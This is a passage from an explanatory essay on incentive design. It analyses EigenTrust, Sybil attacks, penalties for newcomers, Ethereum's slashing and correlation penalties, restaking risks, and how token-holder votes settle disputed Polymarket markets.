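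So the defence depends on choosing the right peers to trust at the start. Kamvar and colleagues stress that these pre-trusted peers must not include any member of a malicious group, but they leave open how best to choose the peers.

### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks, most of them with 60 ordinary honest peers and three pre-trusted ones. A peer chose among the sources that answered its request with probabilities proportional to their scores. (Always choosing the top scorer overloaded a few popular peers.)

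In a simulation where 40% of peers sent only decoy files and passed their trust to one another in a ring, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining bad downloads came from honest peers, who sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

Attackers did better with more sophisticated strategies. In a network where 20 of the 73 peers were malicious, 28% of all downloads were bad if the malicious peers sent good files half of the time. The most efficient attack used spies, which uploaded only good files and gave all the trust they earned to the peers sending bad files. With spies, attackers needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 bad files downloaded, compared with over 1,000 when each peer mixed good and bad files. Spies keep their own records clean and exploit the assumption that peers who supply good files also rate others honestly.

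EigenTrust does not protect against a peer that sends one virus in every hundred uploads. Like the eBay dealer who cheats only on the guitar, this peer has an excellent record and does its damage in a single transaction.

These results assume that the scores are computed correctly. A hash function assigns other peers to calculate each peer's score, and they settle disagreements by majority vote. A malicious group with more than 40% of the network could therefore corrupt the scores.

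The simulations also fix in advance which peers are honest, so they are good evidence that EigenTrust can steer downloads away from bad peers but don't test whether it gives peers a reason to behave well. A high score by itself brings a peer more requests to serve, which is a burden, so the reputation loss L could even be negative. Kamvar and colleagues suggest rewarding high scorers with more bandwidth or better connections. As many as a quarter of Gnutella's peers shared no files at the time, so good conduct evidently needed some reward.

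### One party, many names

EigenTrust reserves 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero, since newcomers could otherwise never earn a score. An attacker who creates thousands of identities can make up most of this pool, send one decoy file from each identity and then discard that identity. The attacker has no reputation to lose, and real newcomers are so outnumbered that downloaders rarely pick them.

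This is a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities. The term comes from Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, which argued in 2002 that a large network can't prevent such attacks without some central authority to vouch for identities. Douceur imagines a computer that knows the others only through the messages they send. The only direct way for two of them to prove that they are distinct is to do something together that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute or storing twice as much data. Douceur shows that such tests have several weaknesses:

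- Participants have unequal resources. If the test is easy enough for the weakest machine to pass, somebody with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand participants.
- The tests have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise an attacker can pass one, free up the machine and pass the next under another name, without limit.
- Letting accepted members vouch for new ones makes things worse. If q vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can vouch for any number of others.
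- Even honest vouchers have to coordinate their testing. With 1,000 of them and q = 50, an attacker with the weakest machine can visit 20 separate groups of 50 in turn and get 20 names accepted.

Some networks rely on a hidden authority even though they appear to have none. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identifies each machine partly by its internet address, and so depends on the organisation that allocates addresses.

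Douceur requires a strict one-to-one match between participants and names, but a market could work with a weaker standard. If creating a name requires solving a puzzle that uses a few cents of electricity, each name has a price. This doesn't prove that two names belong to different people, but it may be enough to deter cheating that gains less than a new name costs.

### Scores that fakes can't raise

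A network that can't keep out fake identities might still be able to score peers in a way that makes the fakes useless. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) worked out when this is possible for symmetric reputation functions. Traupman calls a system symmetric if relabelling the nodes doesn't change their reputations, so only the pattern of ratings counts. PageRank is symmetric, but EigenTrust isn't, because it treats the pre-trusted peers differently.

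In a Sybil strategy, a party splits into several identities, divides the trust it receives from others among them, and adds whatever ratings it likes between them. There are two standards of protection:

- A function is *value-sybilproof* if no such strategy gives any of the party's identities a higher score than the party had before.
- A function is *rank-sybilproof* if no such strategy lets any of them catch up with a peer that used to rank above the party.

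Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, states the strong form of the theorem, that no symmetric reputation function is rank-sybilproof even if the attacker may add only one identity. With unlimited fakes, the theorem holds because the attacker can replicate the entire network, including its most trusted peer. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the original peer from the copy, so both get the same score.

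The solution is to measure trust from a particular starting peer. Max-flow, one such method, treats ratings as pipes of different widths and scores a peer by how much could flow to it from the starting peer. In the example above, with A as the starting peer and the shares as widths, C scores 1.0, B 0.9 and D 0.1. E and F can't score more than 0.1 either, because anything that reaches them has to pass through the narrow pipe from C to D. Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof.

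It is not rank-sybilproof, because an attacker can lower other peers' scores. Suppose the starting peer gives X a rating of 5 and Y a rating of 1, and X gives Y a rating of 5. Y scores 6 and X scores 5. If X moves its rating of Y to a fake identity that nobody else trusts, Y's score drops to 1 and X ranks above Y.

PathRank ranks peers by the shortest chain of trust from the starting peer, counting strong ratings as short steps. It is value- and rank-sybilproof because a peer can interfere only with chains that pass through it, and the peers at the end of those chains already rank below it. Loiseau takes these results from the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011).

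Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. They describe max-flow as rank-sybilproof too because no fake can outscore the attacker, which is true but overlooks the example of X and Y. Their more important objection is that both standards apply to one identity at a time. Under max-flow, D could create a hundred fakes with a score of 0.1 each. If that score is enough to get some service from other peers, D can get the service a hundred times.

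### Why newcomers have to pay dues

A bad peer can use fake supporters to look good. A simpler method is whitewashing, in which the peer drops its bad name and takes a new one. Whitewashing gains nothing under EigenTrust, but only because newcomers score zero and are treated as poorly as known cheats. Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

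In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. In each period a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everybody can see the full history of every name.

If names are permanent, everyone can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate for just one period with anybody who has just cheated. This punishment has no effect when names are free, because the cheat comes back in the next period as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one mistake would end cooperation for good.

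A system of dues for newcomers works. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will be veterans next period. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer's first period is then worth −0.05 on average and a veteran's is worth 1.06, a gap of 1.11. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, so the expected loss from starting again is 1, which equals the gain from cheating. In the deterrence condition, the gap is L and the 90% chance takes the place of β.

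The dues waste about 5% of what full cooperation would produce, or 11% if a fifth of the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after a period in which somebody misbehaved would help little, because in a large population somebody misbehaves by mistake in almost every period.

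Real communities impose such dues in various ways. When people trade cards for the game Magic online, for example, a trader without an established reputation has to send a card first and hope the other trader reciprocates.

An entry fee for each name would also deter cheating, but without the waste, since the money only changes hands. However, people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick consider a mix of poor players and wealthy ones who care a hundredth as much about each unit of money. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the wealthy from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 from taking part.

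Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent name per community, without knowing which name belongs to whom. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a name the intermediary never sees. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so everybody would choose a permanent one. With these names, there are no dues for newcomers, and everyone cooperates except by mistake. However, the intermediary still has to check who each applicant is, which makes it the sort of central authority that Douceur thought a network needs.

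### What a fresh start does to the penalty

In the running example, cheating gains an extra 90. If buyers permanently shun a cheat, the cheat loses all future business, so L = 200. But if the cheat can return under a new name at a cost of K, and buyers treat newcomers like anyone else, L is the smaller of K and 200.

| Cost of a new name, K | Reputation loss, L | Expected penalty, 0.8 × 0.95 × L | Enough to offset the gain of 90? |
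|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 38 | No |
| 118.4 | 118.4 | 90 | Just |
| 200 or more | 200 | 152 | Yes |

When new names are free, cheating is as profitable as it was when buyers ignored records, even though every buyer now reads every record and avoids every known cheater. Better detection doesn't help either. Even with certain detection (p = 1), a new name would have to cost about 95 to deter cheating.

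Newcomers could instead pay gradually, by selling at cost for a while. This would have to last 18 periods to deter an established seller from starting again under a new identity. But it does little to deter newcomers from cheating, because one caught on a first sale only has to restart the 18 periods, which costs about 4. Buyers should therefore trust newcomers only with very small jobs. A fee paid in advance, by contrast, deters cheating from the first sale onwards.

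That fee of 118.4 is more than half of everything an honest seller will ever earn. It also works only if buyers shun known cheats, because otherwise a cheat doesn't need a new name. A refundable stake of about the same size doesn't depend on buyers in this way, and a cheat can't escape it by changing names. Friedman and Resnick mention this option in a footnote, but point out that a stake, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

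Staking is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study networks in which participants who have staked money for one duty take on others. A dishonest participant can split its money among several identities, then either keep some of them out of an attack or attack with several at once. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both strategies.

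## Ethereum: taking deposits from validators who break the rules

Participants in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, put up stakes without the kind of central authority that Friedman and Resnick thought a stake needs. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), they had staked 43.8 million ETH, the network's currency, at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of all ETH in existence. Ethereum doesn't need a judge because its harshest penalties apply only to offences that the offender's own signatures prove.

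### Why signing two histories once cost nothing

Ethereum is a ledger of payments shared by thousands of computers. New payments go into blocks, and each block refers to the one before it, so a chain of blocks is a history of who owns what. Validators extend this history. Each one deposits at least 32 ETH and runs a program that signs messages for it. Every 12 seconds, the software picks a validator at random to propose a block. Once per epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes, each validator also signs a vote for the history it has seen. Validators earned about 2.63% a year for this work in late 2026.

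The main danger is that the chain splits into two competing versions. A buyer could pay a merchant in one block, collect the goods, and then support a rival block in which the same coins go back to the buyer. If the rival chain wins, the payment is erased. In Bitcoin, adding a block takes a lot of computing power, and a machine can work on only one chain at once. Early proof-of-stake currencies instead gave people the right to add blocks in proportion to the coins they held. After a split, they held the same coins on both chains and could sign blocks on both without losing anything.

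In *Slasher*, Buterin (2014) explains why validators would sign competing chains. Suppose a signature on the winning chain pays 1, and a rival chain has a 1% chance of winning. Signing only the leading chain then earns 0.99 on average, and signing both earns 1. Large holders might refrain from signing both to protect the currency's value, but a small holder's signature hardly affects which chain wins, so signing every chain was in effect a dominant strategy for small holders.

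### From lost rewards to lost deposits

Buterin, who later led Ethereum's development, proposed making signers wait 1,000 blocks, a little over eight hours, before they could spend their reward. If anyone found two signatures by the same address on different blocks at the same height and published them during that time, the signer would lose the reward and the finder would receive a third of it.

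Cheats could have avoided this penalty by leaving no pair of conflicting signatures to find. In PPCoin, the first proof-of-stake currency, each chain chose its signers in a separate random draw. Someone with 0.1% of the coins would be chosen on both chains at once only one time in a million, and could then withhold one signature. Slasher therefore chose its signers using data 2,000 blocks old, from before any plausible split, so the same people could sign on both chains.

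The most a signer could lose was still a single reward. That is more than enough to deter someone who hopes to gain 0.01, but an attacker could buy the signature by offering twice the reward. The next step was to require security deposits, which a history published by the Ethereum Foundation (2016) dates to 2014. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) then made the whole deposit the penalty.

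Casper looks only at checkpoints, which were every hundredth block in the 2017 design and now come once per epoch. A vote names two of them, a source and a later target on the same branch. Votes count in proportion to deposits, so a validator gains nothing by splitting one deposit among many identities. Three definitions follow:

- If validators with at least two-thirds of the stake vote for the same source and target, the two checkpoints have a *supermajority link*.
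- A checkpoint is *justified* if an unbroken series of these links leads to it from the first block.
- A justified checkpoint is *final* once a supermajority link runs from it to the very next checkpoint.

Users can treat a payment as irreversible once a later checkpoint is final. A validator loses its deposit for breaking either of two rules. It must not sign two different votes whose targets are at the same height, and it must not sign one vote that lies inside the span of another. For example, signing a vote from height 5 to height 6 and another from 4 to 7 breaks the second rule. Today's Ethereum also slashes a validator that proposes two different blocks for the same 12-second interval, called a slot.

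### Why two final histories expose a third of the stake

Suppose two checkpoints on different branches, A and B, both become final. Let A be the lower one, at height 5. If both are at the same height, either can be A.

1. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the stake must share at least one-third of it, since two-thirds plus two-thirds is one-third more than the whole.
2. Because A is final, two-thirds of the stake voted for a link from A to its successor at height 6.
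3. Because B is justified, a series of links runs from the first block to B. Neither A nor its successor is in this series. Otherwise B would be a descendant of A, and the two would not conflict.
4. If the series includes a checkpoint at height 5 or 6, two-thirds of the stake voted for that checkpoint, and two-thirds voted for A or its successor at the same height. At least one-third did both and broke the first rule.
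5. If the series skips both heights, one of its links jumps over them, say from 4 to 7. Two-thirds of the stake voted for this link and two-thirds for the link from 5 to 6. At least one-third did both and broke the second rule.

This property is called accountable safety. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes the protocol Ethereum runs on, mentions that other researchers have checked Casper's proof by computer. The definition in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) adds an equally important condition, that the evidence must practically never implicate an honest validator. Casper meets this condition because validators who follow the rules never sign such a pair, and nobody can forge their signatures.

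### Who reports the offence

On eBay, the detection probability p depended on buyers' willingness to complain and on what they thought was fair. On Ethereum, two signed messages are enough. As *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) points out, they are valid evidence on any chain, even one that never included the offending votes. (A false report about an event outside the ledger leaves no such pair of signatures, so somebody has to judge it.)

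Somebody must notice the pair of conflicting messages, and a proposer must include it in a block. The proposer earns 1/4,096 of the offender's balance for this, about 0.0078 ETH for a 32 ETH validator. The code allows a separate reward for whoever found the evidence, but *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online handbook eth2book, explains that Ethereum doesn't use it because a proposer could steal the report. Detection therefore relies partly on volunteers, although one volunteer is enough.

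Offences are usually reported quickly. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) finds that 81% of the offences punished up to May 2023 were reported within ten slots, or two minutes. This figure excludes offences that nobody reported. In *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, He and Li (2022) found that more than 75% of the violations in data from a leading Ethereum explorer had escaped slashing, but they couldn't yet tell whether the fault was in Ethereum's incentives or in the explorer's data. Even if p were only 0.25 for isolated offences, it would be much higher for an attack on finality, which leaves millions of contradictory signatures that anyone can see.

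### What a validator loses

The penalties are now much more lenient than Casper's original rule for an isolated offence, and equally severe for a mass one. Ethereum's *Electra* specification, the part of the 2025 Pectra upgrade that covers validators, sets the current amounts. A slashed validator has to leave, and its remaining money stays locked for about 36 days. It loses money in three ways:

- It immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance. Before Pectra it lost 1/32, or 1 ETH out of 32.
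- It pays the ordinary fines for missed votes for the whole 36 days, whatever it does. Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide by a staking company, puts these at about 0.05 ETH.
- After 18 days it pays a *correlation penalty*, which depends on how much other stake the network slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence.

If B is the validator's balance, X is all the stake slashed in that window and T is the total stake, then

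**correlation penalty = B × min(3X/T, 1)**

With a multiplier of 3, the penalty reaches 100% when X is a third of the total stake, the smallest amount that can produce two final histories. The next table shows the penalty for a validator with 32 ETH when the total stake is 43.8 million ETH.

| Stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| This validator alone | 0.00007 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
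| 40 validators | 0.003 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| One-third of all stake | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

A validator slashed alone loses about 0.2% of its deposit, plus about 0.08 ETH in rewards it would have earned over the next 36 days. If a third of the network is slashed together, those validators lose their entire deposits, a total of 14.6 million ETH.

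Pectra reduced the initial penalty because it also raised the maximum balance on which a validator can earn rewards from 32 to 2,048 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, written for that change, starts from the fact that the initial penalty grows with the balance. A firm that merged 64 validators into one would have risked an initial penalty of 64 ETH for a single mistake under the old fraction, but now risks 0.5 ETH. Pectra also changed how the correlation penalty is calculated. It used to be rounded down to a whole number of ETH, so it was zero in small incidents. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

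The evidence for a slashing is an almost perfectly accurate record of what a validator signed, but it doesn't show why. The correlation penalty uses scale as a proxy for intent, since attacks on finality need a third of the stake and most accidents involve only a few machines. But if a bug in a shared program made a third of validators sign twice, they would lose as much as if they had conspired.

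### Who has been caught

The network had slashed 248 validators by 15 May 2023, 230 of them for contradictory votes and 18 for proposing two blocks. The research group MigaLabs (2024) had counted 438 by September 2024. Rated's data page *Slashings* listed 573 in mid-2026, in 151 events, the largest involving 77 validators. Together, the slashed validators lost about 0.001% of all staked ETH.

Nearly all slashings seem to have been accidents. As far as Edgington can determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps to have a backup if one failed. The two machines received slightly different information and signed conflicting votes. Both professional firms and hobbyists have made this mistake. The exchange Kraken is first on Rated's list, with 108 slashed validators, followed by Bitcoin Suisse with 99.

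A typical case occurred on 10 September 2025 among validators using SSV Labs' software, which divides each validator's work among several operators. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), the network slashed one validator at 11:51 and another 39 about an hour and a half later. All 39 belonged to Ankr, a staking company, which shut down the operators within half an hour of the group's first slashings. Ankr later confirmed that, during maintenance, its staff had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV's system. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* puts one validator's loss at 0.3 ETH, about five times what the formula gives for a 32 ETH balance, so either that validator held more or the figure is wrong.

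The exception came in April 2023, when a malicious proposer exploited a flaw in a relay, a service that passes finished blocks to proposers, and took about $20 million from trading bots, according to Flashbots' *Post mortem*. The proposer had signed two blocks for the same slot, and Unchained reported that the network slashed the validator after it had collected the profit. Under the rules at the time, a validator slashed alone lost a little over 1 ETH. Even its full deposit was worth only about $60,000, so the network had no penalty large enough to deter the offence. American prosecutors sought a heavier penalty by charging two brothers with fraud, but DL News reported in November 2025 that the trial had ended with a divided jury.

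A record with hundreds of accidents and no attack on finality does not prove that the stakes deter attackers, because I would expect the same record if nobody with enough stake had ever wanted to attack.

The correlation penalty, the heaviest part of the schedule, is also untested. Edgington notes that no validator paid one above zero under the rules before Pectra.

The record is a little more informative about carelessness, because Pectra cut the cost of an isolated mistake from over 1 ETH to about 0.06 ETH. If fear of the fine had kept operators careful, mistakes should have become more common. Rated's figures show 92 slashed validators in the year to mid-2026, up from 50 the year before, but 39 of the 92 were Ankr's. Without those, the total rose only from 50 to 53. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the fine did little to prevent mistakes, and that operators were careful for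 other reasons or didn't know they were making a mistake. Staking firms have customers to lose, for example, so a reputation loss L may still matter to them even though the network treats every deposit alike.

### What an attack would cost

A coalition that wants to create two final histories is deterred if the attack would yield less than the coalition expects to lose. If detection and punishment are certain, that loss is at least a third of all stake. CryptoSlate's figures imply a price of about $4,300 per ETH in September 2025, at which a third of the stake would be worth about $63 billion.

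Without slashing, an attack would cost very little. Eric Budish argued this in earlier work, which *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) summarises. If people can freely become validators, they will keep joining until the rewards just cover the cost of locking up their money, so the rewards indicate the cost of holding stake. At a yield of 2.63%, all validators together earn about 1.15 million ETH a year, or 132 ETH an hour. Matching the entire existing stake for an hour would therefore cost an attacker about 132 ETH, and the attacker would then get back the 43.8 million ETH staked. Ethereum's entry queue would force a newcomer to lock up the money for many months, but not a firm that already runs many validators.

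Bitcoin's defenders have traditionally replied that an attack would destroy the value of the currency, including the attacker's own holdings. Budish and colleagues find the evidence for such crashes weak, and object that a crash hurts honest holders as much as the attacker. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every attack costs the attacker a lot of money while honest participants keep theirs. Whether such a protocol can exist depends on assumptions about who is online and how long messages take.

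| Honest participants | Messages | Attacker's share of resources | Can a protocol punish only the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some may be offline | Arrive within a known time | Half or more | No |
| All stakeholders online | May take arbitrarily long for an unknown period | One-third or more | No |
| All stakeholders online | Arrive within a known time | Less than two-thirds | Yes, with slashing |

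The first result rests on a symmetry between two camps with equal stake. One camp goes silent, builds its own history as if the other were offline, and publishes it later. Nobody has signed twice, and a latecomer can't tell which camp was honest, so any rule that fined the guilty camp would fine the honest one if their roles were reversed. The result applies to Bitcoin and to proof-of-stake currencies that simply follow the longest chain.

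In the second case, three camps hold equal stakes. One is an attacker, and the other two are honest but cannot communicate with each other. The attacker, who can reach both, votes with each honest camp and pretends not to have heard from the other. Each honest camp sees two-thirds of the stake in agreement and confirms its own history. The attacker has signed votes for both histories, but it has sold its stake by the time the honest camps can compare signatures.

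The positive result requires honest validators to receive proof of guilt before the attacker can cash out, and then to agree on a new ledger without the attacker's stake. Budish and colleagues construct a protocol that does this by adding a third round of voting to an existing two-round design. The "known time" in an emergency may be days or weeks, long enough for people to phone one another if the network is down. A protocol that keeps running when just under a third of the stake is hostile can punish attackers with up to two-thirds of the stake. Requiring 80% of votes could raise that limit to 80%, but attackers with a fifth of the stake could then halt the protocol.

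Ethereum resembles this protocol but lacks the third round, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But the results explain some of its rules. Ethereum fines validators for being offline, which makes the assumption that everyone is online more realistic, and it delays withdrawals so that evidence has time to spread.

### Bribes, bets and early exits

An attacker who doesn't own a third of the stake can bribe validators who together do. When the only deterrent is a fall in the currency's price, small bribes work, because one validator's signature barely affects the price and the signer receives the bribe directly. Slashing is supposed to fix this by making each signer lose their own deposit. Budish and colleagues cite work by Deb and others concluding that bribes would then have to be large.

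Under Ethereum's correlation penalty, a validator caught signing twice loses more if many others are caught too. Suppose an attacker offers every validator 1 ETH to sign twice. A validator who expects everyone else to refuse should accept, since it would lose only about 0.14 ETH, including lost rewards, but one who expects a third of the network to accept should refuse, since it would lose 32 ETH. So even with the stake, honesty is not a dominant strategy against this offer. If validators correctly predict one another, those holding just under 1% of the stake will accept, and the attack will fail. To recruit a third of the network, the attacker would have to cover those validators' full deposits, which total 14.6 million ETH. But an attacker who persuaded each validator that hardly anyone else had accepted could pay far less. Operators who stake their customers' money may also be cheaper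 to bribe, since they don't bear the whole loss.

Another objection is that an attacker could bet against ETH before attacking. Without slashing, this would defeat the price-crash deterrent completely, because the attacker could cover its own holdings with a bet of the same size and profit from any bet beyond that. With slashing, the winnings would also have to cover the confiscated deposit. If the attack cut the price by 30%, an attacker who forfeited 14.6 million ETH would need to have bet against about 49 million ETH, or 40% of all ETH, to break even. Finding enough people to take the other side without being noticed would be difficult. Still, the condition requires an upper limit on the gain from every possible source, and nobody can calculate one for a hostile government that doesn't care about profit.

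Finally, validators might withdraw their stake before anyone detects the attack. Ethereum lets at most 256 ETH leave per epoch, so withdrawing a third of the total stake would take about 250 days. A single validator can leave in just over a day when there is no queue, but most reports arrive within two minutes.

Validators who left long ago are harder to deter because they have no deposit left to lose. If they once held two-thirds of the stake, they could use their old keys to sign an alternative history from that time. Buterin and Griffith propose that users' software should never reverse a checkpoint it has already accepted as final, and that users should go online at least every month or two. They show that offenders can't escape the penalty if deposits stay locked for more than four times the longest communication delay, and they propose a lock of about four months. These measures don't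 protect someone connecting for the first time, who has seen neither history and must get a recent checkpoint from a trusted source.

### One stake for several services

Restaking, in which validators pledge one deposit to several services, creates the same temptation a seller faces when taking orders from ten buyers at once. Suppose a stake of 100 secures three services, and an attacker could steal 40 from each. Stealing from one service would mean losing the stake of 100 to gain 40, but stealing from all three at once would gain 120 for the same loss.

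Losses can also spread. If a software error destroys some stake, the services it protected become cheaper to attack. Anyone who attacks them forfeits their own stake, which leaves other services exposed. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, show how a safety margin limits this. If every attack costs at least 10% more than it yields, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake can't lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. In general, the initial loss can grow by a factor of at most 1 plus 1 divided by the margin, so a margin of 1% would allow 0.1% to become 10.1%.

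Checking that the margin exists is difficult because the number of possible combinations of validators and services grows quickly with the size of the network. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) proves that finding a profitable attack is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Durvasula and Roughgarden offer simpler tests that only safe networks pass, though some safe networks may fail them. *Elastic Restaking Networks* also finds cases where sharing a stake is safer than dividing it. In these cases, a combined network is more robust than two separate networks with the same total stake, because an attacker on any one service faces a larger deposit.

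## UMA and Polymarket: penalties when token holders decide what is true

Two contradictory signatures are enough to prove an offence on Ethereum, but somebody has to judge the evidence to decide whether two governments have reached a deal. The prediction market Polymarket leaves disputed decisions to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. They stake their tokens, vote on the answer, and lose a little of their stake if they vote with the minority.

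People on Polymarket trade shares in the answers to questions about the world. A "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 9 cents means traders put the chance at about 9%. But the payout depends on the answer the settlement system records, so anyone who can get a false "yes" recorded can buy shares at 9 cents and collect $1 for each.

### From a proposal to a vote

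A disputed question goes through these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within the challenge period, the answer stands.
2. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond and challenge it. As Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, explains, the first challenge only resets the question and opens it to a new proposal. A later challenge can send it to the token holders.
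3. Holders who have staked UMA submit hidden votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
4. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins if at least 5 million UMA take part and 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round.
5. Stakers who chose a different answer, or didn't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake. The winners share this money in proportion to their own stakes.

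UMA's software cannot determine whether a vote is correct, although UMA describes the losing voters as wrong. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the code, describes the penalty more literally, as a transfer from minority voters and absentees to the majority.

Few questions get this far. Nechepurenko counts 1,604 disputes in 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Most votes seem routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,323 past votes and finds that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning the proposer had answered before the market's rules allowed.

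### The minerals market

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading volume. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Somebody had proposed "yes", somebody else had challenged it, and the token holders had voted for it. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

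Many users blamed a single large holder, or "whale". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report by Wu Blockchain that this holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million UMA, about 25% of the votes. According to CoinDesk, Polymarket said that the market had resolved too soon and contrary to expectations, but that this was not a "market failure" and so did not warrant refunds. UMA defended its voting system in an article that June, saying it had "resolved the truth over 55,000 times", and did not mention the minerals market.

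If 65% of staked tokens had to agree, a quarter of the votes was not enough to win, and holders of at least another 40% also voted "yes". Some may have misread the rules or the news. Others may have expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for opposing it. The vote totals don't show how many voters had either reason. Reaching 65% wouldn't have taken many people, though. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%.

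The penalty could hardly have deterred anyone who had bet on the outcome. For a stake of 5 million UMA, it is 5,000 UMA, or $10,000 at $2 per token. Someone who bought 11,000 "yes" shares at 9 cents would have paid $990 and made a profit of about $10,000, enough to cover the penalty. Voters also pay the penalty only if they lose the vote. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that the majority votes the other way, so p is zero for a group that controls the majority.

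### New rules and new disputes

In August 2025 UMA restricted who may propose answers on Polymarket. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports an initial list of 37 addresses. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* adds that anyone may still dispute a proposal, and that premature proposals by inexperienced users had delayed markets by up to four days. The whitelist might well have prevented the "yes" proposal in the minerals market, but it didn't change who votes or what voters lose by voting for a false answer.

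Later changes have also given administrators more control. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes how Polymarket's newer contracts connect to a managed version of UMA's system, where administrators can set the bond and challenge period for each question and restrict who may settle it. Polymarket also plans its own token, which could replace UMA voting, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. Changing the token would not by itself fix the incentives.

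Disputes continued through 2026. In May, a Wall Street Journal analysis found that some of the token holders deciding disputes also held positions in the same markets (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In June, a much larger market stalled over the word "permanent", because the contract required a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit in July alleging that the process is open to manipulation. At the start of December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported another contested market, in which traders had challenged two successive "yes" proposals.

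Polymarket defends itself by saying that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, a figure quoted in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. That is reassuring about the typical contract, but the few that go to a vote could still hold much of the money, since one contract can be worth as much as thousands of others. The company's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the dispute process "messy" and promised fixes.

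### Why voters follow the expected majority

Suppose a small voter has staked 10,000 UMA out of a total of 20 million, all the staked UMA is voted, and 20% of it ends up in the minority. The minority loses 4,000 UMA in total, which is shared among the majority. The small voter gains 2.5 UMA if they are in the majority and loses 10 UMA if they are in the minority.

| | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
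|---|---|---|
| Votes for the true answer | +2.5 | −10 |
| Votes for the false answer | −10 | +2.5 |

The payoffs depend only on whether the voter matches the majority. Voting for the truth is best if the voter thinks the majority will probably do the same, and voting for the falsehood is best if not. So universal truth-telling and universal lying are both equilibria, and neither truth-telling nor lying is a dominant strategy. eBay's buyers and sellers were in a similar position, except that here the stake itself makes each person's best choice depend on everyone else's.

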